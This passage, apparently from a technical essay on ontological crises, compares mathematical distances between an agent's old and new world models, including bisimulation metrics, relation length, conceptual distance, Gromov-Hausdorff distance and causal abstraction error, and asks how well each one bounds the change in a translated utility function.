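where R is the reward, P(s, a) is the distribution over next states, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. T is the transport cost. Imagine one distribution as piles of sand and the other as holes to fill, where moving a unit of sand from u to v costs d(u, v). T is the cost of the cheapest plan that fills every hole.

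Suppose a room can be either warm or cold, and one action leaves it warm with probability 0.9 while another leaves it warm with probability 0.8. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 0.1 of probability from warm to cold. The transport distance is the probability moved multiplied by the distance between the states, so it is 0.1 if warm and cold are at distance 1, and 0.03 if they are 0.3 apart. The total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases.

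The definition looks circular, because d appears inside the transport cost. Ferns and colleagues solve this by iteration. They start with a distance of zero between all states, put it into the right-hand side to get a better distance, and repeat. Suppose cold rooms A and B have success rates of 0.90 and 0.89, a warm room stays warm, and each step in a warm room gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 the rounds go as follows:

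| Round | A to B | A to warm | B to warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0090 | 1.0900 | 1.0990 |
| 3 | 0.0107 | 1.0981 | 1.1088 |
| 4 | 0.0109 | 1.0988 | 1.1098 |
| Limit | 0.0110 | 1.0989 | 1.1099 |

The first round compares only the immediate rewards, so A and B look identical. The second also accounts for the 0.01 of probability that leads to a different state. Later rounds add the effects of those differences, each multiplied by another factor of γ. In the limit, two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

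Ferns and colleagues also prove that the distance bounds differences in value. Write V*(s) for the highest expected discounted reward that an agent can get from state s. If the distance uses the agent's own discount, then

|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

In the example, V* is 8.901 for A and 8.890 for B, so the difference equals the distance, 0.011. The bound is often looser than this, since two states can have the same value for different reasons.

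Basing the distance on transport cost matters for smoothness. Ferns and colleagues merged nearby cells of a five-by-five grid in separate runs with a transport-based distance and one based on total variation, which was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. At high discounts, the total variation version switched abruptly from merging no cells to merging all of them as they relaxed the tolerance.

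*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2023) studies a distance that takes less computation because it pairs next states independently instead of finding the pairing with the smallest average distance. However, a state can then be at a positive distance from itself. For example, if a state leads to a fair coin toss, two independent tosses disagree half the time. An agent that kept its model would therefore count as having changed it. Subtracting the average of the two self-distances fixes this, but the result no longer satisfies the simple bound on values.

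### States of different models

The distance so far compares states within one model. To compare states from two models, we can treat the models as a single larger one that keeps their states separate. Total variation is useless for this comparison because the two models' next states never overlap, so the distance between a next-state distribution from one model and one from the other is always 1. Transport cost still works because it needs only a cost for each pair of states.

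Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, compare the two models directly. For a state s of model 1 and a state s′ of model 2, they set

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ · T(P₁(s, a), P₂(s′, a)) ].

Researchers had used this formula before without proving that it behaves like a distance. Tao and colleagues prove that it is symmetric, and that for any state s″ of a third model, d(s, s′) is at most d(s, s″) + d(s″, s′). To prove this inequality, they combine the best transport plan from model 1 to model 3 with the best plan from model 3 to model 2. The result is a valid plan from model 1 to model 2, though not always the best one. The bound on optimal values also carries over, so V₁*(s) and V₂*(s′) differ by at most d(s, s′).

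If the models have the same states and the agent has merely revised some probabilities, each state stays close to its counterpart. Writing B for the largest difference between any reward in one model and any reward in the other, the distance is at most

1/(1 − γ) · max over s and a of [ |R₁ − R₂| + γB/(1 − γ) · TV(P₁, P₂) ].

For a heater revised from 0.90 to 0.89, with γ = 0.9 and B = 1, the bound is 0.9. The actual distance between the two cold states is 0.011, so the bound is about eighty times too large. But it shrinks to zero as the size of the revision goes to zero, as a test of continuity requires.

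Tao and colleagues also ask what happens when an agent uses a policy from model 1 in model 2. The agent needs a map f that sends each state of model 2 to a state of model 1, and in state s′ it does what the policy prescribes for f(s′). This map runs in the same direction as a translation map. The most the agent can lose in model 2, from any starting state, is

2/(1 − γ) · max d(f(s′), s′) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · (the policy's largest loss in model 1).

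The first term is smallest when f picks the nearest old state. For the heater it is 0.22, and the actual loss is zero. Tao and colleagues tested their bound on random models with 20 states and five actions, running 100 trials at each of nine discounts. Their bound held, but an earlier empirical measure of the distance between models failed to bound the loss.

### What the hidden states add

Two models can make identical predictions and still have a nonzero bisimulation distance. Suppose someone covers a coin today, reveals it tomorrow, and then puts it away. In one model, the person tosses the coin before covering it, so today's hidden state is already heads or tails. In the other, the person tosses it tomorrow, just before revealing it. The agent can't tell the two models apart, whatever policy it follows.

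The bisimulation distance between the starting states is positive. Suppose a visible mismatch counts as 1 for each step it lasts. Today's covered heads and today's untossed coin look the same, but tomorrow the first will show heads and the second will show heads only half the time, so they are γ/2 apart. Covered tails is also γ/2 from the untossed coin. The starting states are one step earlier, so they are γ²/2 apart, or 0.405 at γ = 0.9.

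Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*. They show that, for models without actions, the bisimulation distance is the smallest expected difference between the random histories of the two models, over all ways of matching them that don't depend on later events. Without that restriction, we could pair covered heads with the histories in which tomorrow's toss lands heads, and the distance would be zero.

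This helps an agent that wants today's covered coin to be heads, because a continuous rule can now give the agent different values in the two models. Unlike a predictive distance, the bisimulation distance also separates the model of the room from the model whose states are histories of heating and lamp readings.

However, bisimulation doesn't help with the coin under a cup that nobody can lift. Heads and tails look the same and lead to the same observations, so they are bisimilar, and both are at distance zero from a model with no coin. Bisimulation also doesn't distinguish a room from a machine that drives the lamp if the machine's states change with the same probabilities as the room's, so a continuous rule still has to give the agent the same values in both.

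### One distance for two whole models

The continuity condition requires a distance between models, but so far we have only distances between states. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) uses the distance between the models' initial states. This is natural if each model has a known starting point, but it is unaffected by anything the agent can't reach from there.

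*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any state in either model to the nearest state in the other. It is a pseudometric and doesn't require an initial state, but a single odd state can determine its value. If a new model adds a room unlike anything in the old one, with no door leading to it, the Hausdorff distance may become large while the distance between the initial states stays the same.

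Ferns and colleagues wanted to use such distances to find the k-state model closest to a given large model. An agent could also ask whether its old model was close to the best one it could have had with so few states.

### Four cells against five

None of these papers works out the corridors, but the numbers are easy to find by hand. Give two cells a cost of 0 if their readings agree and 1 if they don't. Every move has a certain result, so the transport cost is simply the distance between the two resulting cells, and

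d(s, s′) = mismatch(s, s′) + γ · max over left and right of d(next s, next s′).

Start at both right ends and look for the walk that produces the most disagreement. After three steps to the left, the agent is at the left end of the old corridor but still in the interior of the new one, so the readings disagree. One step right makes them agree, and one step left makes them disagree again. Alternating like this gives

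γ³ + γ⁵ + γ⁷ + … = γ³ / (1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.9 this is 3.84, out of a possible 10. At γ = 0.5 it is 0.17, out of a possible 2. The other pairs at γ = 0.9 are:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 3.84 | 5.26 | 5.74 | 10 | 10 |
| Old 2 | 5.65 | 4.26 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 10 |
| Old 3 | 10 | 5.16 | 4.74 | 4.26 | 5.65 |
| Old 4 | 10 | 10 | 5.74 | 5.26 | 3.84 |

The cell nearest to each end is the corresponding end, and the new middle cell is equally far from both old interior cells. This agrees with the best map that de Blanc found and does not support the two tied maps that blended a cell next to an end.

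The Hausdorff distance between the corridors is 4.74, almost half the maximum, and comes from the middle cell. An extra cell matters less in longer corridors. With 40 and 41 cells, the right ends are only 0.09 apart at γ = 0.9 and the Hausdorff distance is 0.71, because the agent needs many steps to discover the difference.

### Where the new reward comes from

The corridor calculation used readings because the standard formula compares R₁ with R₂, which requires both models to have rewards already. The agent knows R₁, which we can take to be the old utility of the state it is in, but it does not know R₂ until it has translated its goals.

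The missing rewards affect which states match. Suppose we drop the readings and give both right ends a reward of 1 and every other cell 0. At γ = 0.9, the right ends are now 2.52 apart. New cell 2 is nearest to old cell 1 rather than old cell 2, and the new middle cell, which used to tie, is nearest to old cell 2. The cells line up from the right because only the distance to the right end now matters. The agent would therefore need the new rewards to find the matching that is supposed to give it those rewards.

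Even with the rewards filled in, the bound on a transferred policy's loss can give very little information. "Always go right" is the best policy in both corridors, so transferring it loses no reward. At γ = 0.9 the bound is about 77, although no policy can lose more than 10. At γ = 0.5 the bound is 0.67, and the largest possible loss is 2.

Calo and colleagues show that the construction works with any cost for pairs of states, so the cost can measure a difference in observations instead of a difference in reward. Observations can be compared before any translation, which avoids the circularity. When they are random, total variation distance can measure the mismatch. But someone has to decide how bad each mismatch is. The 0/1 cost treats confusing the two ends of the corridor as no worse than confusing an end with the interior. This approach also assumes that the agent cares only about things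 that eventually show up in its observations, which rules out the coin under the cup.

We could choose the new rewards that bring the new model as close as possible to the old one. Suppose the agent starts at the right end in both models, and we minimise the distance between these two cells, counting only differences in reward. If the agent takes the same actions in both corridors, new cells 1, 2 and 3 are never paired with the old right end, while new cell 5 always is. So new cells 1, 2 and 3 should have reward 0, and new cell 5 should have reward 1.

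New cell 4 is the difficult one. After one step left, the agent is in new cell 4 and old cell 3, which is worth 0. If it walks to the left wall and back, it reaches new cell 4 just as it would have reached the old right end, which is worth 1. A reward of x for new cell 4 is wrong by x in one case and by 1 − x in the other. The second case takes at least seven steps to reach, so the discount makes it count for less. If γ is below about 0.83, it counts for so little that the best choice is x = 0. For larger γ, the best compromise is

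x = γ⁴ / (1 + γ⁴),

which is 0.40 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.99. As γ rises past 0.83, the best x jumps from 0 to about 0.32.

De Blanc wanted the agent to value only the right end, and this method produces that result only if the agent discounts the future heavily enough. It is strange for the value the agent places on standing one step short of the end to depend on how far ahead it looks. The method effectively treats the old goal as a list of rewards for sequences of actions and aims to reproduce that list, which is hard to justify when the old model was wrong about where those actions lead.

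It also relies on knowing that the two starting cells correspond. For example, in the world that is permanently in c or d, the agent gives c utility 1 and d utility 0. If we minimise the Hausdorff distance between rewards, giving 1 to new c and 0 to new d produces a distance of zero, but so does the reverse. This is the earlier problem of using the utilities to determine the matching.

The agent could compute distances between states from their readings and then give each new state the utility of the nearest old one. In the corridor, the right end gets utility 1 and the other cells get 0. The middle cell is equally near two old states, but both have utility 0, so the tie doesn't affect the result. If the old utilities were 0, 1, 2 and 3, the agent would need a rule for breaking the tie.

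Picking the nearest state also makes the utilities jump again. In the old model the signal appears with probability 0.6 in c and 0.4 in d. If it appears with probability 0.51 in new c, then at γ = 0.9 new c is 0.9 from old c and 1.1 from old d. At 0.49 the distances swap, so old d is nearest and the utility of new c drops from 1 to 0.

We can avoid this jump by using all the distances instead of only the smallest. Mathematicians have a standard way to extend a function from some points to others without making it steeper:

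U′(s′) = min over old states s of [ U(s) + K · d(s, s′) ].

K must be large enough that any two old states differ in utility by at most K times their distance. Old c and d are 2 apart and differ in utility by 1, so K = 0.5 is enough. New c then has a utility of 0.55 when the signal's probability is 0.51, and 0.45 when it is 0.49. If the model hasn't changed, c keeps its utility of 1 and d keeps its utility of 0. By the triangle inequality, revising the new model changes each translated utility by at most K times the distance between the two versions of that state.

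This doesn't contradict the earlier result that no rule can preserve isomorphisms and be continuous in both models together, because K depends on the old model. As old c and old d become harder to tell apart, K grows without limit, and if they are bisimilar, no K works. So the method assumes that the agent's old utilities were equal for states that behave alike.

It also gives poor answers when the models are far apart. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, K is 0.19 and the new utilities are 0.73, 0.81, 0.90, 0.81 and 1.07. The right end is still the best place to stand, but the agent now has little reason to go there. At γ = 0.5 the new utilities are 0.13, 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 and 1.06, which is closer to what the agent wanted.

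### What the discount does

The discount γ determines how much a difference counts if it takes a long time to appear. As a share of the maximum, the distance between the two right ends is γ³/(1 + γ), which is 8% at γ = 0.5, 38% at γ = 0.9, and approaches one half as γ approaches 1. For a very patient agent, lengthening the corridor barely reduces this distance. With 40 and 41 cells and γ = 0.999, the right ends are still 48% of the maximum distance apart. Whether there is a principled way to choose γ is discussed in a later section.

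For any fixed γ below 1, the distance changes continuously with the model. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, prove that if two versions of a model have the same rewards, the distances between their states differ by at most

2Bγ / (1 − γ)² · (the largest total variation distance between their transition probabilities),

where B is the range of the rewards. With B = 1, the factor in front is 4 at γ = 0.5, 180 at γ = 0.9 and 19,800 at γ = 0.99.

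The same growth increases the amount of data an agent needs. Tao and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples that guarantees an accurate estimate of the distance. For models with two states and rewards between 0 and 1, an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples of each action in each state at γ = 0.5, and about 6 million at γ = 0.9. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

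Without a discount, continuity can fail completely. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, study models with no actions, in which each state carries a visible label. Their distance is the probability that two states ever lead to different labels, when we match their random moves so as to make this as unlikely as possible. They give three examples with coins:

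- If we toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and do the same with a coin that lands tails 51% of the time, the distance is about 0.02. It shrinks to zero with the bias.
- If one coin always lands heads and we toss another until it lands tails, the distance is 1 however small the second coin's chance of tails is. If that chance is exactly zero, the distance is 0.
- If we toss a fair coin and a slightly biased one forever, the distance is also 1.

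A tiny change in the world model can make the distance between two states jump up but not down, so states that seem alike may turn out to be far apart.

Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, show exactly when the distance jumps. They follow two states together, matching their moves as well as possible. The distance is continuous at that pair if and only if, with probability 1, the two paths either show different labels or reach the same state. It can jump when the paths may keep showing the same labels forever without meeting, because a small change can eventually separate them. In one of their examples, the distance jumps from 1/4 to 3/4. They also give an algorithm that checks every pair for continuity in polynomial time.

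Their result is a problem for comparing two world models, because paths in separate models can never reach the same state. If we allow any small change to the probabilities, including new transitions, the undiscounted distance between states in the two models is therefore continuous only where it is already 1. Suppose two identical models each contain a lamp that has burnt out for good, and we revise one model so that its lamp has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of coming back on permanently. The undiscounted distance between the dark states jumps from 0 to 1. The discounted distance, with γ = 0.9, rises from 0 to 0.00009, out of a possible 10.

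### Different actions

All of these distances assume that an action has the same name in both models. An agent that gets a new body, or learns that one of its actions was really two, needs a distance that doesn't assume this. Tao and colleagues extend their distance by comparing pairs of a state and an action. They match each action available in one state with the closest action available in the other, and define the distance between the states as the largest distance between matched actions. This distance is still symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and bounds the difference in optimal value.

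Suppose one four-cell corridor has its reward at the right end and another has it at the left end. If "left" and "right" keep their meanings, the two rewarded cells are 9 apart at γ = 0.9, because repeatedly moving right keeps the agent at the reward in one corridor and takes it away from the reward in the other. If actions can be matched freely, the distance is zero, because the corridors are mirror images.

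The flexible distance matches actions separately for each pair of states, so "left" may correspond to "right" in one cell and "left" in the next. To transfer a policy, the agent has to know which action to substitute in each state, and Tao and colleagues prove their bound on its loss only for an agent that always substitutes the closest action. An agent that has just discovered that its controls are reversed could do this, but one that assumes they are reversed because the two models then fit better might walk away from the reward.

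## Measuring distance by internal structure

Predictive distances and bisimulation compare two models by what the agent will eventually observe. We could instead compare the models' internal structure, such as their features, their concepts, the distances between their states, or the effects of changing one of their variables. Each choice gives a different distance, and only some limit how much a translated utility can change.

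### Features, worlds and relations

Armstrong (2021) calls the models in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* generalised models. Each one has a set of features and a probability distribution over worlds, where a world is a complete list of the values that all the features take. *Generalised models as a category* gives the temperature of a room and whether the room is empty as examples of features. A feature can have several values at once, or none. For example, the temperature has no value if the room doesn't exist. Unlike the models in earlier sections, generalised models have no separate actions or time steps.

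To connect an old model with a new one, Armstrong uses a relation r, which is a list of pairs. Each pair contains an old world and a new world that could describe the same situation. Write Q₀ for the old model's distribution and Q₁ for the new one's. Two distributions are compatible under r if we can send each old world's probability along the pairs in r and end up with exactly the right probability in each new world. When Q₀ and Q₁ are not compatible, we can adjust them until they are. The length of the relation is the smallest total adjustment that works:

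L(r) = min [ |Q₀ − Q₀′| + |Q₁ − Q₁′| ], over all compatible pairs Q₀′ and Q₁′.

Here |P − Q| is the sum over worlds of the differences between P and Q, which is twice the total variation distance.

For example, in a toy gas law, pressure P and volume V take whole-number values from 1 to 4, all 16 combinations are equally likely, and the temperature is T = PV. Then the agent adopts a model of bouncing atoms. Every arrangement of atoms has a pressure, a volume and a temperature, and r pairs it with the gas-law world that has the same three values. Suppose the atomic model agrees with the gas law except when P = 4 and V = 1, where the temperature is 5 half the time instead of always 4. To make the models compatible, we have to move 1/32 of the probability from arrangements with temperature 5 to arrangements with temperature 4. This takes 1/32 from one group and adds 1/32 to the other, so L =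 1/16.

L is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions are already compatible. It also obeys a triangle inequality, so relating a first model to a third through a second gives a length of at most the sum of the two lengths. The inequality requires every world with positive probability to have a partner with positive probability in the other model. Under the same requirement, Armstrong proves that for any α from 0 to 1, there is an underlying model with both sets of features that differs from the old model by αL and from the new one by (1 − α)L. At α = 1, the new model is exactly right and all of L is the old model's error.

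He proposes L as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is. A crisis, he says, involves a completely different way of seeing the world, similar predictions in standard situations, different predictions in unusual ones, and different probabilities for the unusual situations. L combines the last three, but he concedes that it is unaffected by the first. To capture the first, he suggests measuring how strongly the features of the two models depend on each other. One such measure adds up the entropies of the separate features and subtracts the entropy of the whole distribution. This gives 3.08 bits for the toy gas law, but 6.16 bits if we list the temperature twice under different names.

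Ordinary learning also affects L. If an agent keeps its old worlds, relates each one to itself, and rules out a possibility that had a probability of 0.3, L is 0.6 out of a maximum of 2, even though no goal needs translating.

### Why the relation needs constraints

L depends on r, and a poor choice of r makes it meaningless. If every old world relates to every new one, any two distributions are compatible, because we can divide each old world's probability among the new worlds in the proportions given by Q₁. So L = 0 for any two models. Adding pairs to a relation can never increase L, so an agent that searched for the relation with the smallest L could always choose this relation. If it then gave each new world the average utility of the old worlds related to it, all new worlds would have the same utility.

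A relation with few pairs can also be wrong. L, like de Blanc's score, is zero for both ways of matching the two sides of a fair coin, although one matching reverses the agent's preference.

For a fixed relation, L does limit the change in expected utility. If every world has a partner, L/2 is the smallest share of probability that has to pass between unrelated worlds when we turn one distribution into the other. Let R be the range of the old utilities, and let V be the largest difference in utility between two old worlds that share a partner. Probability that passes between related worlds changes the utility by at most V, and the rest changes it by at most R. The agent's expected utility therefore changes by at most

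V + R · L/2.

In the gas example, V is zero because each arrangement of atoms has only one partner. If utility equals temperature, the range is 15 and the bound is 0.47, while the actual change is 0.03. When everything relates to everything, V equals R and the bound allows any change.

The bound applies to an average over worlds, not to each world separately. As Armstrong notes, L may be small only because the situations in which the models differ are unlikely, and, as with natural latents, an agent pursuing a goal could make those situations common.

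Morgan Rogers, a category theorist, argued in 2022 that Armstrong had never settled which relations to allow. Armstrong lists five conditions a relation might have to meet, but learning from evidence violates all of them, because the worlds that the evidence rules out are not related to any world in the new model. Rogers also found it unclear what a yes-or-no relation between worlds means when the models differ on how the world works. He was certain that nobody had yet identified the right class of relations.

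Rogers suggested replacing the relation with a probability distribution over pairs of worlds whose marginals are Q₀ and Q₁. This would also supply a translation map, since it determines the probability of each old world given a new one. This seems to me an improvement, but it leaves the main choice open. A distribution that treats old and new worlds as independent always has the right marginals and again makes every new world equally good.

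### Counting concepts

Logicians use a stricter test. They ask whether a translation preserves everything a theory can prove. *Distances Between Formal Theories* (Friend, Khaled and colleagues, 2018) treats a theory as a set of sentences in a formal logic. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each can define the other's terms, and translating a sentence into the other theory and back gives a sentence equivalent to the original. For example, a theory of "less than" is equivalent to a theory of "less than or equal to", because we can define either term using the other and equality.

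The conceptual distance between two theories is the smallest number of steps that leads from one to the other, or infinity if no sequence of steps does. One step adds a new basic term to a theory, along with axioms about it, as long as the enlarged theory proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. Reversing such an addition also counts as one step. Moving between definitionally equivalent theories takes no steps.

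The conceptual distance between classical and relativistic kinematics is one. Special relativity has no notion of absolute rest, and adding a term that picks out one group of observers as being at absolute rest makes it definitionally equivalent to classical kinematics. Classical kinematics also allows observers that move at the speed of light or faster, but removing them adds no distance, because the theory without them is definitionally equivalent to the theory with them. The distance can't be zero because the original theories are not equivalent.

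The distance takes only whole-number values, so every theory is at least 1 away from any theory that is not equivalent to it. Because models are isolated in this way, continuity requires only that equivalent theories get the same values. A Lipschitz bound can require more, but a useful one is hard to find. If utilities range from 0 to 1, every rule that treats equivalent theories alike satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 1. A smaller K does restrict the rule, but the restriction is much too strong because of a theorem that Friend and colleagues prove. In ordinary first-order logic, two theories with finitely many basic terms are either infinitely far apart or at most 2 apart, provided neither can describe a world with just one object.

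The proof combines two terms into one. Suppose a theory has the terms "x is a coin" and "x shows heads". We can replace them with a single relation B(x, y, z). When y and z are the same object, B holds if x is a coin, and when they are different, B holds if x shows heads. We can recover both original terms from B, so adding it counts as one step. Repeating this combines any finite vocabulary into one term.

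Their results imply that classical kinematics is at most 2 away from the arithmetic of whole numbers, since both have finite vocabularies and describe only infinite collections of objects. With K = 0.1, the agent's values could differ by at most 0.2 between the two theories, even though the theories have almost nothing in common.

Finite models have the opposite problem, because the complete theories of two finite structures of different sizes are infinitely far apart. If we describe de Blanc's corridors this way, a corridor of four cells is infinitely far from one of five, and a corridor of 40 is infinitely far from one of 41. Friend and colleagues note that this may seem strange for similar structures, but reply that the distance compares theories, not the structures themselves.

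A small conceptual distance doesn't limit the change in a translated utility. An agent that wanted to be at absolute rest would lose its goal when it adopted special relativity, although its old and new theories are as close as two non-equivalent theories can be, but an agent that wanted to be at rest relative to the Earth would lose nothing. At distance zero, the agent can restate any goal that it can express as a formula, but the two theories may still disagree about the facts. Suppose one theory's only claim about a heater is that its success rate is 0.9, and another's is that the rate is 0. If both include arithmetic, each can define the other's number, so they are definitionally equivalent and the distance between them is zero.

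Friend and colleagues list the distance between classical and statistical thermodynamics as an open problem. De Blanc's temperature example is a change of this kind, but knowing that the distance was 1 or 2 would not tell the agent what to do about its goal.

### Matching the distances inside each model

The mathematician Mikhail Gromov found a way to compare two spaces that share no points. It requires distances between points within each space, but not between the two spaces. We match points in one space with points in the other, then check how well the distances within the first space agree with the corresponding distances within the second.

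A correspondence is a relation in which every point of each space has at least one partner. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance between X and Y is

d_GH(X, Y) = ½ · min over correspondences C of [ max |d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)| ],

where the maximum runs over all pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) in C. The quantity in square brackets is the worst disagreement between an old distance and the matching new one.

Suppose the old model of the room has the states cold, mild and warm, and the new model has the states a, b and c. The internal distances are as follows:

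| Old pair | Old distance | New pair | New distance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold and mild | 1 | a and b | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| mild and warm | 2 | b and c | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| cold and warm | 3 | a and c | 3 | 0 |

If we match cold with a, mild with b and warm with c, the worst disagreement is 0.1. No other correspondence does as well, so the distance is half of that, 0.05. Matching the states in reverse order gives a worst disagreement of 0.9. Relating everything to everything gives 3, because c is then matched with both cold and warm, which are 3 apart, while c is at distance 0 from itself. Comparing internal distances therefore rules out this last relation, which is the one that made L useless.

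The Gromov-Wasserstein distance uses probabilities as well. Instead of a correspondence, it uses a joint distribution π over pairs of old and new states, with the right totals for each model, as Rogers suggested for worlds. In its simplest form, the distance is

½ · min over π of Σ |d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)| · π(x, y) · π(x′, y′).

If the three states in each model are equally likely, the best π matches them in order, and the distance is 0.022. The independent distribution is usually a poor choice here because it pairs each state in one model with states in the other that are far from each other.

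Rare states affect the two distances very differently. Suppose the new model also has the state "on fire", with probability 0.001 and at distance 10 from each of the other three states. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance rises from 0.05 to 4, but the Gromov-Wasserstein distance rises by less than 0.01.

Someone still has to supply the internal distances. One option is the bisimulation distance between the states of each model, calculated from sensor readings because the agent does not yet have the new rewards. Another is the number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Each model can then have its own sensors, so an agent could in principle compare a model that predicts thermometer readings with one that predicts camera images. But the two sets of internal distances must be on comparable scales.

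Ignoring the readings also loses information. If we measure de Blanc's corridors in steps, neighbouring cells are 1 apart, the ends of the old corridor are 3 apart, and the ends of the new one are 4 apart. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is therefore at least ½, and several correspondences achieve this minimum. Any one of the old cells can be matched with two neighbouring new cells. Reversing the corridor also gives the same distance, so an agent that wanted to stand at the right end might end up wanting to stand at the left. Adding a penalty for matching cells with different readings would prevent the reversal, but then the readings would have to be comparable again.

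Whether a small distance limits the change in utility depends on the correspondence. Suppose the old utility is Lipschitz with constant K. If a new state has two partners under the best correspondence, they are at most 2 · d_GH apart, because the new state is at distance zero from itself. So once we fix the correspondence, choosing a different partner changes the translated utility by at most

2K · d_GH.

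For the four-cell and five-cell corridors with old utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1, this bound is 1, the whole range of the utilities. For corridors of 40 and 41 cells with a utility that rises evenly from 0 to 1, K is 1/39 and the bound is about 0.026.

The bound does not cover a change to a different correspondence. In the longer corridors, the reversed match is still just as good, and it lowers the utility of the right end from 1 to 0. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance guarantees even less, because a match with very small total distortion can still send "on fire" to "warm".

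### Matching the effects of interventions

A causal model describes the effects of interventions, which set a variable to a chosen value. Causal abstraction is the study of whether a coarse model predicts these effects as well as a detailed one does. It uses a function τ that maps each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one. If the new model is the more detailed one, τ maps new states to old ones, so it is a translation map, and the translated utility is U ∘ τ.

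There are two ways to predict the result of an intervention in coarse terms. We can carry it out in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model. As *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) explains, a faithful abstraction gives the same result both ways. When the results differ, the abstraction error measures by how much. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses the worst case over all interventions. If P_i is the detailed model's distribution over outcomes after intervention i, and P′_i is the coarse model's distribution after the translated intervention, the error is

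e = max over i of D(τ(P_i), P′_i),

where D is some measure of how far apart two distributions are.

*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) includes a small example with two binary variables, S and C. Setting S to 0 makes the probability that C is 0 equal to 0.88 in the detailed model and 0.80 in the coarse one. Setting S to 1 makes these probabilities 0.38 and 0.30. With total variation distance as D, the error is 0.08 for both interventions.

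This error limits the change in expected utility just as the worst-policy distance did. If U has range R, the expected value of U ∘ τ in the detailed model and that of U in the coarse one differ by at most

R · e

for every intervention that the error covers. If the agent in the example gets utility 1 when C is 0 and utility 0 otherwise, setting S to 0 is worth 0.88 in one model and 0.80 in the other, so the bound is exact. As before, an agent that chooses among these interventions with its old model loses at most twice this amount. Unlike the bound on L, this one does not depend on how likely the agent thought each situation was.

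Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, instead measure the error as the expected distance between the two results, using a distance defined on coarse states. If U is Lipschitz with constant K for that distance, an error of α changes expected utility by at most K · α. They leave the choice of distance to the user, because researchers care about different things. In one of their examples, the distance weights the squared difference in each feature, so a researcher who doesn't care about gender can give it a weight of zero.

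For an agent, the weights in the distance have to fit its goals. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes a person's values as a weighted sum of features. If the utility is Σ cᵢxᵢ and the distance weights the squared difference in feature i by wᵢ, then K = √(Σ cᵢ²/wᵢ). If wᵢ is zero for a feature the agent cares about, no finite K bounds the change in utility.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object that a modeller who has just invented some coarse variables can't know how important they are. This is a good objection when someone is designing a simpler model, but it has less force here because the coarse model is the agent's old model, for which the agent already has a utility function. The agent could therefore define the distance between two old states as the difference in their utilities.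 K would then be 1, and the error itself would be the bound.

### Choosing the map by its error

The bound holds for a given τ, but the agent still has to choose one. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) describes a type of abstraction that allows any map that sends at least one detailed state to every coarse state. Requiring the interventions to match is a stronger condition, but it may not be enough. Suppose that in the old model, heating warms a cold room with probability 0.9. In the new model, heating sets the house on fire with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the room cold. If heating a cold room is the only intervention we test, mapping "on fire" to "warm" gives an error of zero.

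Such a map is harder to maintain when it has to match the models' predictions for more interventions. The old model also predicts that a warm room goes cold with probability 0.3 if the agent waits, and a burning house is unlikely to have the same probability of going cold. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) separates structural requirements, which restrict the maps we may consider, from consistency requirements, which require the models' results to match. Its version of consistency requires the results to match for every setting of the background conditions, not only in their probabilities.

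A very coarse model can have a small error because it predicts so little. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023), a laboratory considers replacing an abstraction whose error is about 0.385 with a one-state model. The one-state model has a lower error but carries no information. Similarly, if an agent's old model had only one state, its goals would translate without error, but the agent would have no preferences to translate.

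Choosing the map with the smallest error can also make the utilities jump. In the earlier example, heating a cold room makes it mild with probability 0.2 and warm with probability 0.7. Suppose that a mild room goes cold with probability c if the agent waits and otherwise stays mild, and that all the other predictions fit whether we map mild to "warm" or to "cold". The errors are then:

| Old state for mild | Heating a cold room | Waiting in a mild room |
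|---|---|---|
| warm | 0 | c − 0.3 |
| cold | 0.2 | 0 |

At c = 0.49, the worst error is 0.19 if mild maps to warm and 0.20 if it maps to cold, so mild gets utility 1. At c = 0.51, the worst error for warm rises to 0.21, so mild gets utility 0. The bound on expected utility holds on both sides of the jump because it compares each translation with the old model, not with the other translation.

If τ stays fixed, small revisions cause less trouble. Suppose the coarse model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one, and a revision moves the detailed model's outcomes by at most α. Beckers and colleagues prove that the error is then at most k · α, where k is the largest factor by which τ magnifies the difference between the original and revised outcomes. But k can be large. If τ maps temperatures of 20 °C and above to "warm" and lower ones to "cold", and the distance between warm and cold is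 1, a revision from 19.99 °C to 20.01 °C gives k = 50.

### Which interventions count

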